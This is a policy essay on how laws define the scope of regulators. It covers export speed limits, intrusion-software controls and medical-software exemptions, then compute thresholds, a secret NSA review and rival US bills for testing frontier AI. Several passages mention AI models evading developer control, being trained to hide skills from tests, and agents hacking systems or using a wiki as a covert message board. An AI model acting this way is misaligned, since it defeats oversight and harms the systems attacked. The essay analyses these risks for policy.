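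An overly broad definition covers harmless products, and officials then have to grant exemptions at their discretion. If the definition is too narrow and misses a danger, officials may stretch its wording or use another power, as the Commerce Department did with export controls in June 2026.

Some laws use a capability definition, which sets a review body's scope by what a product can do or the harm it can cause. Others use a number as a proxy for the danger, such as a computer's speed or, for AI models, the amount of arithmetic used in training (a compute threshold). Numbers are easier to check, but they can become poor measures of the danger.

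### Computer exports

The United States long restricted exports of fast computers because they can be used to design nuclear weapons and break codes. In the 1990s officials measured speed in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. In October 1995 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Sellers needed a licence to ship computers above a set speed to the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, and the limit was lower for military buyers.

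| Limit announced | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The military limit rose 95-fold in a little over six years, doubling about once a year. Officials were mostly following the market, since a fixed limit would soon have covered office equipment.

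After Silicon Graphics sold computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without a licence, Congress passed a law in 1997 requiring exporters to notify the government of any sale to a third-tier country of a computer above 2,000 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second). The president could raise that threshold, but the change took effect only after 180 days. In 1999 Apple's new desktop, the Power Mac G4, exceeded the threshold before an increase had taken effect. Apple ran an advertisement that showed the machine surrounded by tanks and boasted that the government had classed it as a weapon.

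The limit also missed real supercomputers, because a buyer could link many small, legal machines to match the speed of a forbidden one, as Congress's auditors pointed out in 2000. In 2006 the government switched to weighted teraflops, a measure that counts high-precision arithmetic and gives more weight to processors suited to scientific work. That limit has risen too, from 0.75 to 70.

The threshold was too high or too low for much of the time it was in force. But there is little sign that officials used it for other purposes, because a speed limit leaves little to interpret. Manufacturers could also use a price list to show when the threshold was wrong.

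### Intrusion software

The roughly 40 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on which weapons and sensitive technologies to control, then write the controls into their own laws. In December 2013 they added "intrusion software" to the controls because they wanted to stop European companies such as Gamma and Hacking Team from selling spyware to governments that used it on dissidents.

The new definition described how the software works. It covered programs that are designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections and that then extract data or make the machine run outside instructions. The controls applied to the systems for creating and operating these programs and to the technology for developing them, but not to the programs themselves.

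Defenders need much of the same technology. A researcher in Germany who finds a vulnerability in an American browser writes code that exploits it, to show that it is real, and explains to the manufacturer how it works. Companies that test their clients' networks use tools that generate attacks. The definition described only technique, so it could not distinguish these people from a spyware vendor, whose purpose is different.

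In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed to require licences for such exports to every country except Canada. Google warned that it might need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands, partly because explaining a flaw to its own foreign engineers could count as an export. Because of the legal uncertainty, HP withdrew its sponsorship that autumn of a Tokyo hacking contest meant to get flaws reported and fixed. The department received more than 200 comments, nearly all hostile, and dropped its draft.

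Wassenaar works by consensus, so an amendment took until December 2017. It exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks, and narrowed the control on tools to those that command and control intrusion software. The American version took effect in 2022, more than eight years after the original decision.

The definition had less effect on the companies it was aimed at. Italy adopted the controls and then gave Hacking Team a broad export licence, which it withdrew only in 2016, after hackers had published the company's client list. Even when a definition requires a company to apply for a licence, officials can still grant it.

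### Medical software

Congress can also limit a body by listing what its subject does not include. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took several kinds of software out of the legal definition of a medical device, and so out of the FDA's reach. Most were simple cases, such as billing programs and fitness apps, but software that advises doctors was a difficult one.

Such software is not regulated if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals from a sensor. It must work with medical information, and it must support or provide "recommendations" to a health professional. Finally, the professional must be able to review the basis for the advice independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

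The FDA interpreted these conditions narrowly in guidance published in September 2022. Under the guidance, the exclusion did not cover software that gives one specific answer rather than a list of options, puts a number on a patient's risk of a particular disease, or warns of an emergency such as sepsis. Hospitals had been using such programs, believing that Congress had exempted them. An industry coalition petitioned the agency to withdraw the guidance.

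Part of the FDA's reading is sound, because a doctor with two minutes to act on a sepsis alarm is not going to review the basis for it. The rule against single answers is weaker. It rests largely on the word "recommendations" being plural, and a doctor can check one suggestion at least as easily as five.

Congress had also given the agency a public procedure for bringing software back under regulation. If it finds that a program is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, it can publish a proposed order with its evidence, take comments and then regulate the program. The FDA apparently never used that procedure, and got much the same result through guidance, which needs no finding of danger and gives a company very little to challenge in court. In January 2026 the agency relaxed its position, again without any change in the statute, and it now leaves alone some software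 that offers a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate.

### What the FRONTIER Act counts as a catastrophe

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill that would license private assessors of AI developers, has one of the tightest definitions of harm in any AI proposal. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model also has to do the harm by one of these routes:

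- it gives help that is not publicly available with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- it acts without meaningful human oversight, and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The bill excludes information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

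A body bound by this wording would have no authority to grade a chatbot's politics, its effect on jobs or its maker's plans for a factory. The wording is much narrower than "national security", the term that let the government veto the closure of a steelworks. It also gives testers questions they can answer by experiment. To find out whether a model gives help that is not publicly available, testers can give one group of volunteers the model and the internet, and another group only the internet, then compare how far each gets.

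This wording leaves out some serious harm. If a model helped 1,000 swindlers steal $2 million each, the thefts would total $2 billion but probably would not count as a single incident. It is also unclear whether a worm that shut down 5,000 companies in a week would be one incident or 5,000, or whether lost sales would be property damage. Lawyers for a developer and for the government would answer these questions differently, and the damage total could depend on which side a judge agreed with.

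Under the exclusion for public information, the other source cannot be a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose model that chatbots run on. The exclusion would therefore not have covered Anthropic's defence of Fable in June, which was that other models could reproduce the exploit. The company could still have argued that help from a freely downloadable model is "publicly available" under the first route. If foundation models counted as other sources, each developer could point to the others' models, and no model would ever count as dangerous.

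Two other terms are looser. An emergency order requires an *imminent* catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". But a risk is present as soon as a dangerous model exists, so an official could argue that "imminent" adds nothing, though a court would probably try to give the word some meaning. Assessors also have to judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for the model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines the risk closely but not the benefits, so an assessor could count medical discoveries or an American lead over China. Considerations that the definition of harm excludes could then be counted as benefits, much as the nuclear regulators' narrow question about radiation became a general weighing of costs and benefits after *Calvert Cliffs*.

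### The 10^26 line

All of this applies only to frontier models, which the bill defines as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning or other substantial modification. Developers that also pass financial thresholds have heavier duties. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and a "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

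A compute threshold has advantages. Developers plan their computing budgets in advance, so they know before they start training whether a model will exceed it. Officials cannot easily adjust a number to target a company they dislike. And the threshold only determines which developers have to answer questions, so the developer of a harmless model above it just has some extra paperwork.

The same amount of training compute produces more capability every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how quickly by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests) on one scale, giving each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. The predicted score is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100 percent and α sets how steep it is for that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent.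 This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Epoch AI, the research group where most of the team works, explains that the trend in capability is then combined with data on training compute to separate the gains from more computing from the gains from better methods. The estimated gain from better methods is about sixfold a year.

If the computing needed to match a given model keeps falling sixfold a year, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 operations in one year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) used an older estimate of threefold a year, which gives a slower decline.

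| Years from now | Operations needed, sixfold gain a year | Operations needed, threefold gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

On either estimate, a new model with the same capability as one that only just meets the definition today would fall well below it within a year. The same verification study estimates that computing per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with the sixfold gain, that would cut the cost of a given capability nearly eightfold a year. A training run that costs $300 million now would cost about $38 million in a year and $5 million in two. A start-up could then build a model as good at hacking as today's without passing the compute threshold or the financial ones.

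The sixfold figure averages many kinds of test, so it doesn't show how a model's abilities vary between them. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better at coding and worse with images than the scale predicted. A model built for hacking could be more dangerous than its general score suggests.

The bill's threshold of 10^26 operations may already be out of date. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on December 4 that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer operations than that. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes the later stages of training, so the bill's rule on fine-tuning would not bring these models in. A commenter there noted that Mythos and Fable could have used more, since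 Kaplan wrote only "most". Even so, a law meant for the most capable models would miss several from one of the three leading American developers, and Congress has not yet voted on it.

Kaplan also wrote that outsiders had typically overestimated how much computing Claude models used. Although the threshold is public, nobody can tell which side of it a model is on without access to the developer's records of how much computing the model used.

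#### Up but not down

The bill would require a new under secretary of commerce to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the result with reasons. The official would have to aim for a level that covers models posing catastrophic risk and excludes the rest, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Those advances are the reason to lower the compute threshold, but the under secretary could only raise it.

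Letting an official raise the threshold but not lower it makes sense as a guard against scope creep, because the official can only narrow the remit and anyone who wants to widen it has to go back to Congress. The sponsors may also have had the computer export limits in mind. Congress made those limits slow to raise, and they came to cover ordinary desktops. Developers are spending more on computing each year, so a fixed threshold could in time cover models that nobody thinks are dangerous.

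Export officials only had to adjust their thresholds for faster machines. With AI, higher spending pushes ordinary models above the threshold, while better methods let dangerous models fall below it. Raising the threshold addresses the first problem but worsens the second. If an under secretary found, after two years of sixfold gains in methods, that the law missed half the dangerous models, the under secretary could only publish that finding.

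The European Union's AI Act is more flexible. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can raise or lower that threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and a company with a model above it can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The lower threshold alone helps only a little, because at sixfold a year a threshold ten times lower lasts about 15 months longer. The power to adjust matters more, but it also gives officials more room to widen their remit.

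A developer could also be judged by its model's results. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that companies pace themselves by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Better methods lower the loss, so this measure captures improvements that a count of operations misses. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, where models learn to write code, among other things. A threshold based on that loss would miss any hacking skill a model gains afterwards.

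Testing for dangerous abilities directly avoids such stand-ins, but tests also become outdated. Ho and colleagues note that models saturate most benchmarks within years or even months. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote in the title of its November update that AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and "are getting harder to ..." (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

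### The classified threshold

Under President Trump's order of June 2026, the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" and sets the classified threshold of hacking ability that they have to pass. Officials are to "develop and maintain" the benchmark behind that threshold, so they can change the benchmark as often as they like.

A capability threshold need never become outdated. It is also based on the danger itself, so a cheap model with a dangerous skill would exceed it.

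Outsiders have had to piece together what the framework covers from anonymous briefings. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported on August 5 that the review would leave out open models, whose weights anyone can download. The framework expressly places no restrictions on open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Companies also heard that a covered model had to be state-of-the-art and a national-security risk, but officials had not clearly defined either term, a person familiar with the briefing told Fortune (2026).

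The exemption for open models is hard to justify if the review is meant to test for danger. A developer can block a user who misuses a closed model or withdraw the model entirely, as Anthropic did when it switched off Fable for everyone, but nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it. The review depends on companies that want to cooperate, and a lobbyist told Axios that it was never the right tool for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3. That explains why the review would not reach Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, but not why it leaves out open models by American companies.

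The exemption may not last. Mitchell reported that officials told companies at the briefing that they were considering including open models. A week later, a White House official said that open models would be included once they matched Mythos or GPT-5.6, according to 凤凰网's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a Wired article. By this account, the models were improving so quickly that officials had to revise their guidelines as they went along.

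This also changes whether the threshold moves. "State-of-the-art" is relative, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the frontier a "moving relative benchmark". A relative threshold drops last year's best model even though that model is still as good at breaking into networks as it was then. "As capable as Mythos" is a fixed threshold, so more models cross it each year. Nobody outside the briefings can tell which of the two the NSA uses.

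According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the order did not classify the framework around the benchmark, but the framework was unpublished, and open-source developers mostly missed the preview that large companies got. A small developer would therefore have to guess whether the rules applied to it.

### Choosing between a public line and a secret one

Some secrecy is necessary, because a developer that knew the benchmark could train its model to do badly on exactly those questions. The NSA also knows about weaknesses in real systems that it cannot put into a public rule.

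The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out in June that without a public definition, officials can widen or narrow their review without telling anyone. When the definition is public, a company can show that it falls outside, a journalist can compare two cases, and a member of Congress can see that the remit has grown. Outsiders can also find mistakes in it. Apple could run its tank advertisement, and Google could warn that it might need tens of thousands of licences, only because both companies could read the rule.

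The first evidence of how the secret threshold works in practice is not reassuring. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and sometimes slows them. The administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". After Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reported unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might help break encryption, it also asked the companies to pause that work.

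VandeHei names no sources for this and does not say which models the administration rejected. He thinks officials were being sensible, and a government that learns its codes may be breakable has good reason to act. But the order provides for voluntary testing and does not mention rejecting models or stopping a line of research. If his account is right, the review has gone beyond its charter. The president may have approved that privately, but nobody could have objected to a decision that wasn't made openly.

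A threshold has several parts, and only some need to be kept secret. The NSA could publish the ability it is worried about and the level that counts, for instance taking over a company network with active defences, without human help, in at least half of attempts. Britain's AI Security Institute already publishes much of this information when it reports results. The NSA could keep the test network and the attacks secret. Developers might still train a model to hide the skill, but they would have to do so without knowing which network and attacks the test uses.

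Someone other than the NSA could check the part that stays secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency's director both writes the standard and decides who meets it. It proposes that research centres with long-term government contracts, such as those run by MITRE and MIT, assess the standard. Their staff have security clearances and take no money from the developers they would assess. But the centres depend on the Defense Department, to which the NSA belongs, so they would catch technical errors more reliably than political ones.

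A public compute threshold can also be corrected. Congress could define the harm in the statute, as the FRONTIER Act does, and let officials raise or lower the threshold after public notice. Lowering it would bring more models in for testing, but testers would still be looking for the same few catastrophes. Officials might abuse this power by setting the threshold just low enough to catch a particular company, but they would have to do so in a published rule that applied to every developer above the threshold and gave reasons the company could challenge in court.

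## Whether a narrow mandate for AI testing can hold

A short public list of harms could keep AI testers out of politics and industrial policy, provided that officials respect the list and it covers the dangers that matter. The argument for such a list has four steps:

1. A gate over a valuable product attracts demands that have nothing to do with the gate's purpose.
2. AI models mostly produce speech, so whoever controls the gate can always judge content.
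3. A legal limit binds officials only if an outsider can enforce it.
4. The law should therefore confine testing to listed severe harms that a judge can recognise.

### Demands at the gate

The steel deal and Anthropic's promises in June both support the claim about gates. If an AI developer's new model earns $500 million a month while it leads the market, a 45-day suspension costs the company about $750 million. A company that sees a one-in-five chance of suspension would pay up to $150 million to avoid it, whatever the officials are asking for.

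In a June essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a system modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which frontier models would go through technical testing and the government could block or reverse the release of any that failed. Aircraft makers depend completely on certification. It has stayed mostly technical for decades, but it has also attracted unrelated demands. In January 2026, President Trump threatened to withdraw certification from Canadian-built aircraft until Canada approved several American business jets.

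Officials also put pressure on Anthropic without a testing gate, since testing was voluntary when the Commerce Department sent its letter in June. *Leviathan Waking*, an essay in Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, points out that the new testing programme was not yet operating when Anthropic released Fable, and that everything the government had published suggested the company could go ahead. If testers had no power to block models, officials would therefore still apply pressure, but through offices that know less about AI. The claim about gates is a better reason to put strict conditions on a blocking power than to reject one altogether.

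### Speech and actions

The claim about speech is true of chatbots but less true of the tests. Britain's testers could see whether a model had taken over their simulated network without reading its opinions. Models also increasingly act as agents, running software and sending commands, and testers can usually judge an action by its result.

A definition of harm can keep a model's answers about election candidates out of official decisions, but it cannot stop anyone with access to the model from asking about the candidates.

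A testing mandate that excluded all harm done through words would be too narrow, because extortion and fraud consist largely of words. The FRONTIER Act covers both if a model commits them without meaningful human oversight and the damage is large enough. A workable mandate would include words that cause someone a defined injury, but not words that only mislead or offend.

### Who can afford to enforce a limit

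A limit can hold without an outsider to enforce it, since Congress enforced the ban on promoting gun control through the budget alone. A right to sue also does little for a company that needs its regulator's goodwill, as the broadcasters and Anthropic do.

A law on AI testing should therefore give a role to people who do not depend on the department, such as members of Congress who receive a copy of every order. They could expose a breach even if the developer stayed quiet.

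### Hazards that outrun the list

The best reason to doubt a fixed list of AI hazards is that the hazards change faster than Congress legislates. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that in 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents broke into secure systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It also reports that other OpenAI agents took over a German wiki to use as a covert message board, and that Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May. Few legislators would have put any of these hazards on a list a year earlier.

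The lists now under discussion include cyberattacks and loss of control, so they cover these types of incident, but they might exclude these particular incidents as too small. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 notes that no publicly disclosed AI incident has caused damage or injury on the scale these lists require. The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem because its definition covers a foreseeable risk of such damage, so officials could cite a small break-in as evidence that a large one was coming.

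People who favour a short list also disagree about what belongs on it. In June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei wanted mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. By October, Anthropic's draft bill let the government block models over all of these risks except automated AI research.

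This objection applies most strongly to a narrow power to test. The arguments about gates and courts concern the power to stop a product and give little reason to forbid testers from studying unlisted dangers. They support a narrow power to block models alongside a wider freedom to test them and publish the results.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan put forward in July 2026, would leave most of the assessment to private firms. Each of the largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) to judge whether the developer's precautions against catastrophe were adequate.

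Under the U.S. House text, a new under secretary of commerce for AI security licenses the IVOs. An applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. The under secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if its methods become obsolete or if it failed to warn about inadequate precautions in models it verified. An IVO that sells easy approvals therefore risks losing its licence. The same rule gives the government leverage over IVOs, since an under secretary could threaten the licence of one that keeps clearing a company the White House dislikes.

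The IVO would see unredacted records and interview staff. At least every six months, it would send a report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The developer would have 14 days to describe its corrections, and the IVO would have another seven to judge them. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the risk to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

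#### From provisional order to court

The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, with or without a referral. An order could cover part of a model's use or particular categories of people. The secretary could start with a provisional order, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem, or immediately if the danger was too urgent to wait.

After the secretary serves a provisional order, Congress must receive a copy within three days, and the developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the developer can see the information behind the order, and the secretary must show that adequate evidence supports it. But the secretary, or a hearing officer the secretary picks, judges the secretary's own order. The order ends after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner,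 so it lasts at most 37 days if the developer requests a hearing on the first day.

To go further, the secretary needs a final order with a written finding, which the developer can challenge in the federal district court in Washington. The judge can overturn the order if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Before a final order exists, courts can review the provisional order only on a claim that the law itself or the secretary's authority is unconstitutional. If the secretary lets a provisional order lapse, the developer may never get a ruling on it.

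#### The exclusivity clause

The bill makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other restriction on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it. No other law could authorise such a restriction unless it expressly referred to this section of the bill.

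This is much stronger than the disclaimer in the June executive order, which limited only what one section of the order authorised. But whether the clause applies depends on the official's reason for acting. The June letter to Anthropic rested on export controls over emerging technologies and the risk that foreign military intelligence might obtain them. An official could send the same letter again without mentioning catastrophic risk. The developer would then have to persuade a judge that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the official's real reason.

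#### Where judgement gets in

The secretary appoints the under secretary and must consult them before acting, but does not need their agreement. According to the Institute for Law & AI, an earlier draft from June would have moved CAISI out of NIST, authorised $100 million a year for it and put it in charge of the IVO system. The July bill does not mention CAISI.

A final order needs a technical assessment only if the secretary has published methods that bear on the finding, so a secretary who has published no such methods could suspend a model without an assessment. Congress could close this gap by requiring the under secretary to sign an assessment for every final order, and by requiring that any disagreement between the two officials be published.

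The IVOs' standard is also open to pressure, because precautions are "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model's medical advice saves an estimated 500 lives, but the model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing an attack that kills 100,000 people. That is 100 expected deaths, so the model passes. If the IVO puts the chance at one in 100, the expected deaths rise to 1,000 and the model fails. Nobody can yet estimate such chances precisely, so a company with allies in government will find support for its optimistic figures.

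### Anthropic's draft

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying the draft represents proposals Anthropic has promoted since June.

Anthropic's leaked draft bill covers much the same dangers as the FRONTIER Act but gives officials less discretion. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine developers' models. Developers could pay their own evaluators, but not on terms that rewarded a favourable finding. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the draft would have 72 hours to tell the department. The department could not block the model on its own authority. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*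 (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it would have to make its own case in federal court. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains why the power to block a model under Anthropic's draft bill would be harder to use than under the FRONTIER Act. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

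The difference matters when the evidence is mixed. Suppose 12 of 40 volunteers who used a model could plan a dangerous experiment, compared with 5 of 40 who had only the internet. That gap could plausibly be due to chance. Under the FRONTIER Act, a judge would probably uphold the secretary's decision if the secretary had reasonably read the result as a warning. Under Anthropic's draft, the judge would have to be personally convinced, after hearing the developer's experts explain how small the groups were.

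#### The critics' reasons

Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would also override state laws on disclosure, audits and incident reports, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, argued that a law that displaces state rules should at least be able to evolve.

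Hashim sees the draft as the work of a company that has suffered from a capricious executive branch and now wants protection from it. This plausibly explains the blocking rules but poorly explains the self-certified evaluators, because licensing standards would not have helped anyone send the June letter. Hashim also thinks the draft has better rules than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and automated AI research.

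#### Anthropic's answer

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino wants courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over workplace dangers, and to guard against abuse because the power to halt a model is substantial. He accepted that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He said the damage threshold came from California law and agreed it was probably time to reconsider it.

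He also promised revisions that would make clearer that states keep an important role in setting standards for independent evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He offered further discussion of blocking but no specific change.

Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has followed the bills closely, was not satisfied. He argues that a model escaping control is a different kind of danger from a workplace accident because nobody can reverse an escape, so the government should take a model down first and argue afterwards. He adds that the evaluator a developer picks may be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

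Cimino is right that officials abuse such powers, and Anthropic had better evidence of this than anyone. But Congress could allow a short suspension before a judge hears the whole case, then require the department to convince a judge within a week or two. That would deal with both Mowshowitz's emergency and the 45 days that the FRONTIER Act leaves almost without judicial review.

### Four test cases

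The table compares the two bills with the voluntary review that President Trump ordered in June 2026. Each case below covers what officials could do under all three.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Voluntary review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Licensed IVOs | Registered evaluators who certify themselves | The NSA and other agencies |
| Who sets the standards | Under secretary, by public rule | Nobody | The NSA, in secret |
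| Who can block a model | Commerce secretary | A federal judge | Nobody, on paper |
| Court review | After a final order, with deference | Before any block, without deference | None under the order |
| Other federal agencies | Cannot act on imminent catastrophic risk | Cannot suspend a model | Keep all their powers |
| State laws on catastrophic risk | Mostly overridden | Mostly overridden | Unaffected |

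#### An administration wants to punish a critic

Under the voluntary review, officials would turn to other laws, as they did in 2026. The courts offered some protection. Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction against the Pentagon's supply chain designation on March 26, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. The export-control letter was resolved through negotiation before any court ruled on it.

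The FRONTIER Act would make punishment harder to hide. The secretary would have to name a listed catastrophe, send Congress the order within three days and publish any final order. A weak pretext would probably fail in court. But the secretary could act against the under secretary's advice, and 45 days is long enough to make a developer give way, as Anthropic did after 18. The exception for constitutional claims may not help either, because it covers challenges to the law or the secretary's authority, and a developer claiming retaliation would be objecting to the misuse of a valid power. Adding a sentence that let judges hear claims of retaliation at once would be an easy improvement.

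Anthropic's draft protects a critic best in court, where officials would have to prove the danger before they could block anything. But Cimino wrote that the blocking power "doesn't replace" the government's other national security authorities or its export controls. If the final text matched that description, the government could send the June letter again.

#### A model spreads election falsehoods

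Neither bill would let the government block this model. False claims about a candidate do not damage property or injure people in the ways the lists require, and the voluntary review concerns hacking. A narrow mandate would hold here, and the testing body would have to leave a real harm unaddressed.

Other laws cover some of the harms AI can cause. Before New Hampshire's primary in January 2024, a political consultant sent voters calls in which an AI copy of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. The FCC fined the consultant $6 million under a law on faked caller numbers, although a state jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to enforce general laws, such as those against fraud, and to regulate how people use AI.

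These laws punish people who deceive voters, and it is easier to judge whether someone did that than whether a model is truthful. They work badly when the falsehoods come from the model itself and nobody intended them. Testers could still measure how often models give voters the wrong date or polling place, because officials can check such answers against a public record. Giving testers the power to block a model over its answers would recreate CISA's troubles in a worse form, because CISA had no such power.

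#### A foreign open model pulls ahead

If a Chinese company released the weights of a model that outperformed every American one, American developers would ask for protection, and officials would want to provide it.

The FRONTIER Act would give the secretary no reason to act against a foreign model just for being better, because that is not a catastrophic risk. If the model was also dangerous, an order could bind the foreign company, but probably not a stranger who had already downloaded the weights. The bill might not cover the model at all if the company had trained it efficiently enough to stay below the compute threshold. Anthropic's draft would not reach the model any better. According to 凤凰网, only five companies, all American, meet the thresholds in the framework behind that draft. A foreign developer would have no reason to volunteer for the NSA's review.

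In this case, the list of harms would keep protectionism out of decisions to block models, but protectionism could still influence other decisions. Officials could ban the model from government computers, restrict it under trade law or publish unflattering comparisons, and neither bill would stop them. Protectionism could also affect who faces testing and how strictly. American developers could demand lighter requirements. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary could raise the thresholds to exempt some of them, and IVOs could count an American lead among a model's benefits.

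#### A hazard that no list names

Automated AI research is a good candidate, because neither bill names it as a ground for blocking a model. Suppose a model runs a research laboratory by itself and produces three successors in a year. No human understands how they work, but no deaths or damage have occurred.

This would be noticed sooner under the FRONTIER Act than under Anthropic's draft, because IVOs have to keep their methods up to date and the under secretary can order an extra assessment at any time. But the definition of catastrophe would not change, so officials who wanted to intervene would have to argue that these successors might evade human control and kill people. That argument is plausible, but many others that stretched the definition further would be plausible too.

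Anthropic's draft would leave the problem to Congress and preempt most state laws on frontier AI. The voluntary review could adapt fastest, since the NSA can rewrite its secret benchmark overnight.

Congress could get some of that speed openly by letting the under secretary add a hazard to the list for 180 days through a published finding. The addition would then lapse unless Congress passed a law to keep it. If the House and Senate disagreed, the original list would return, which removes the advantage that a deadlock normally gives an agency. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one chamber cannot cancel an executive branch decision by itself, but an automatic expiry does not raise that problem.

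The drawback is that a real danger might drop off the list during a political quarrel, much as the chemical plant programme lapsed during one. Testers should therefore be free to keep studying the danger and reporting on it after the blocking power has lapsed.

### The case for a wider regulator

Many people are more worried about their jobs, their children and unfair decisions by algorithms than about a pandemic started with a chatbot's help. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes one observer who took November's midterm results as a message that voters are unhappy about AI. A testing law that ignored jobs, children and unfair decisions would not address most voters' complaints about AI.

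Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a wider mandate in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department. The dangers it lists include loss of control and foreign weaponisation, but also the erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. Developers would have to take part before deploying an advanced system, or face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has also proposed a framework for a regulator with a wider mandate than the one the FRONTIER Act would create.

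The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would create a testing programme with a broad subject and limited power. Developers would have to submit to testing but would not have to pass. In that respect the programme would resemble the NTSB, which has investigated a wide range of accidents for decades without becoming a licensing body. Its power might not stay limited for long, however, because the bill would also have the Energy Department propose options for further oversight, including possible nationalisation.

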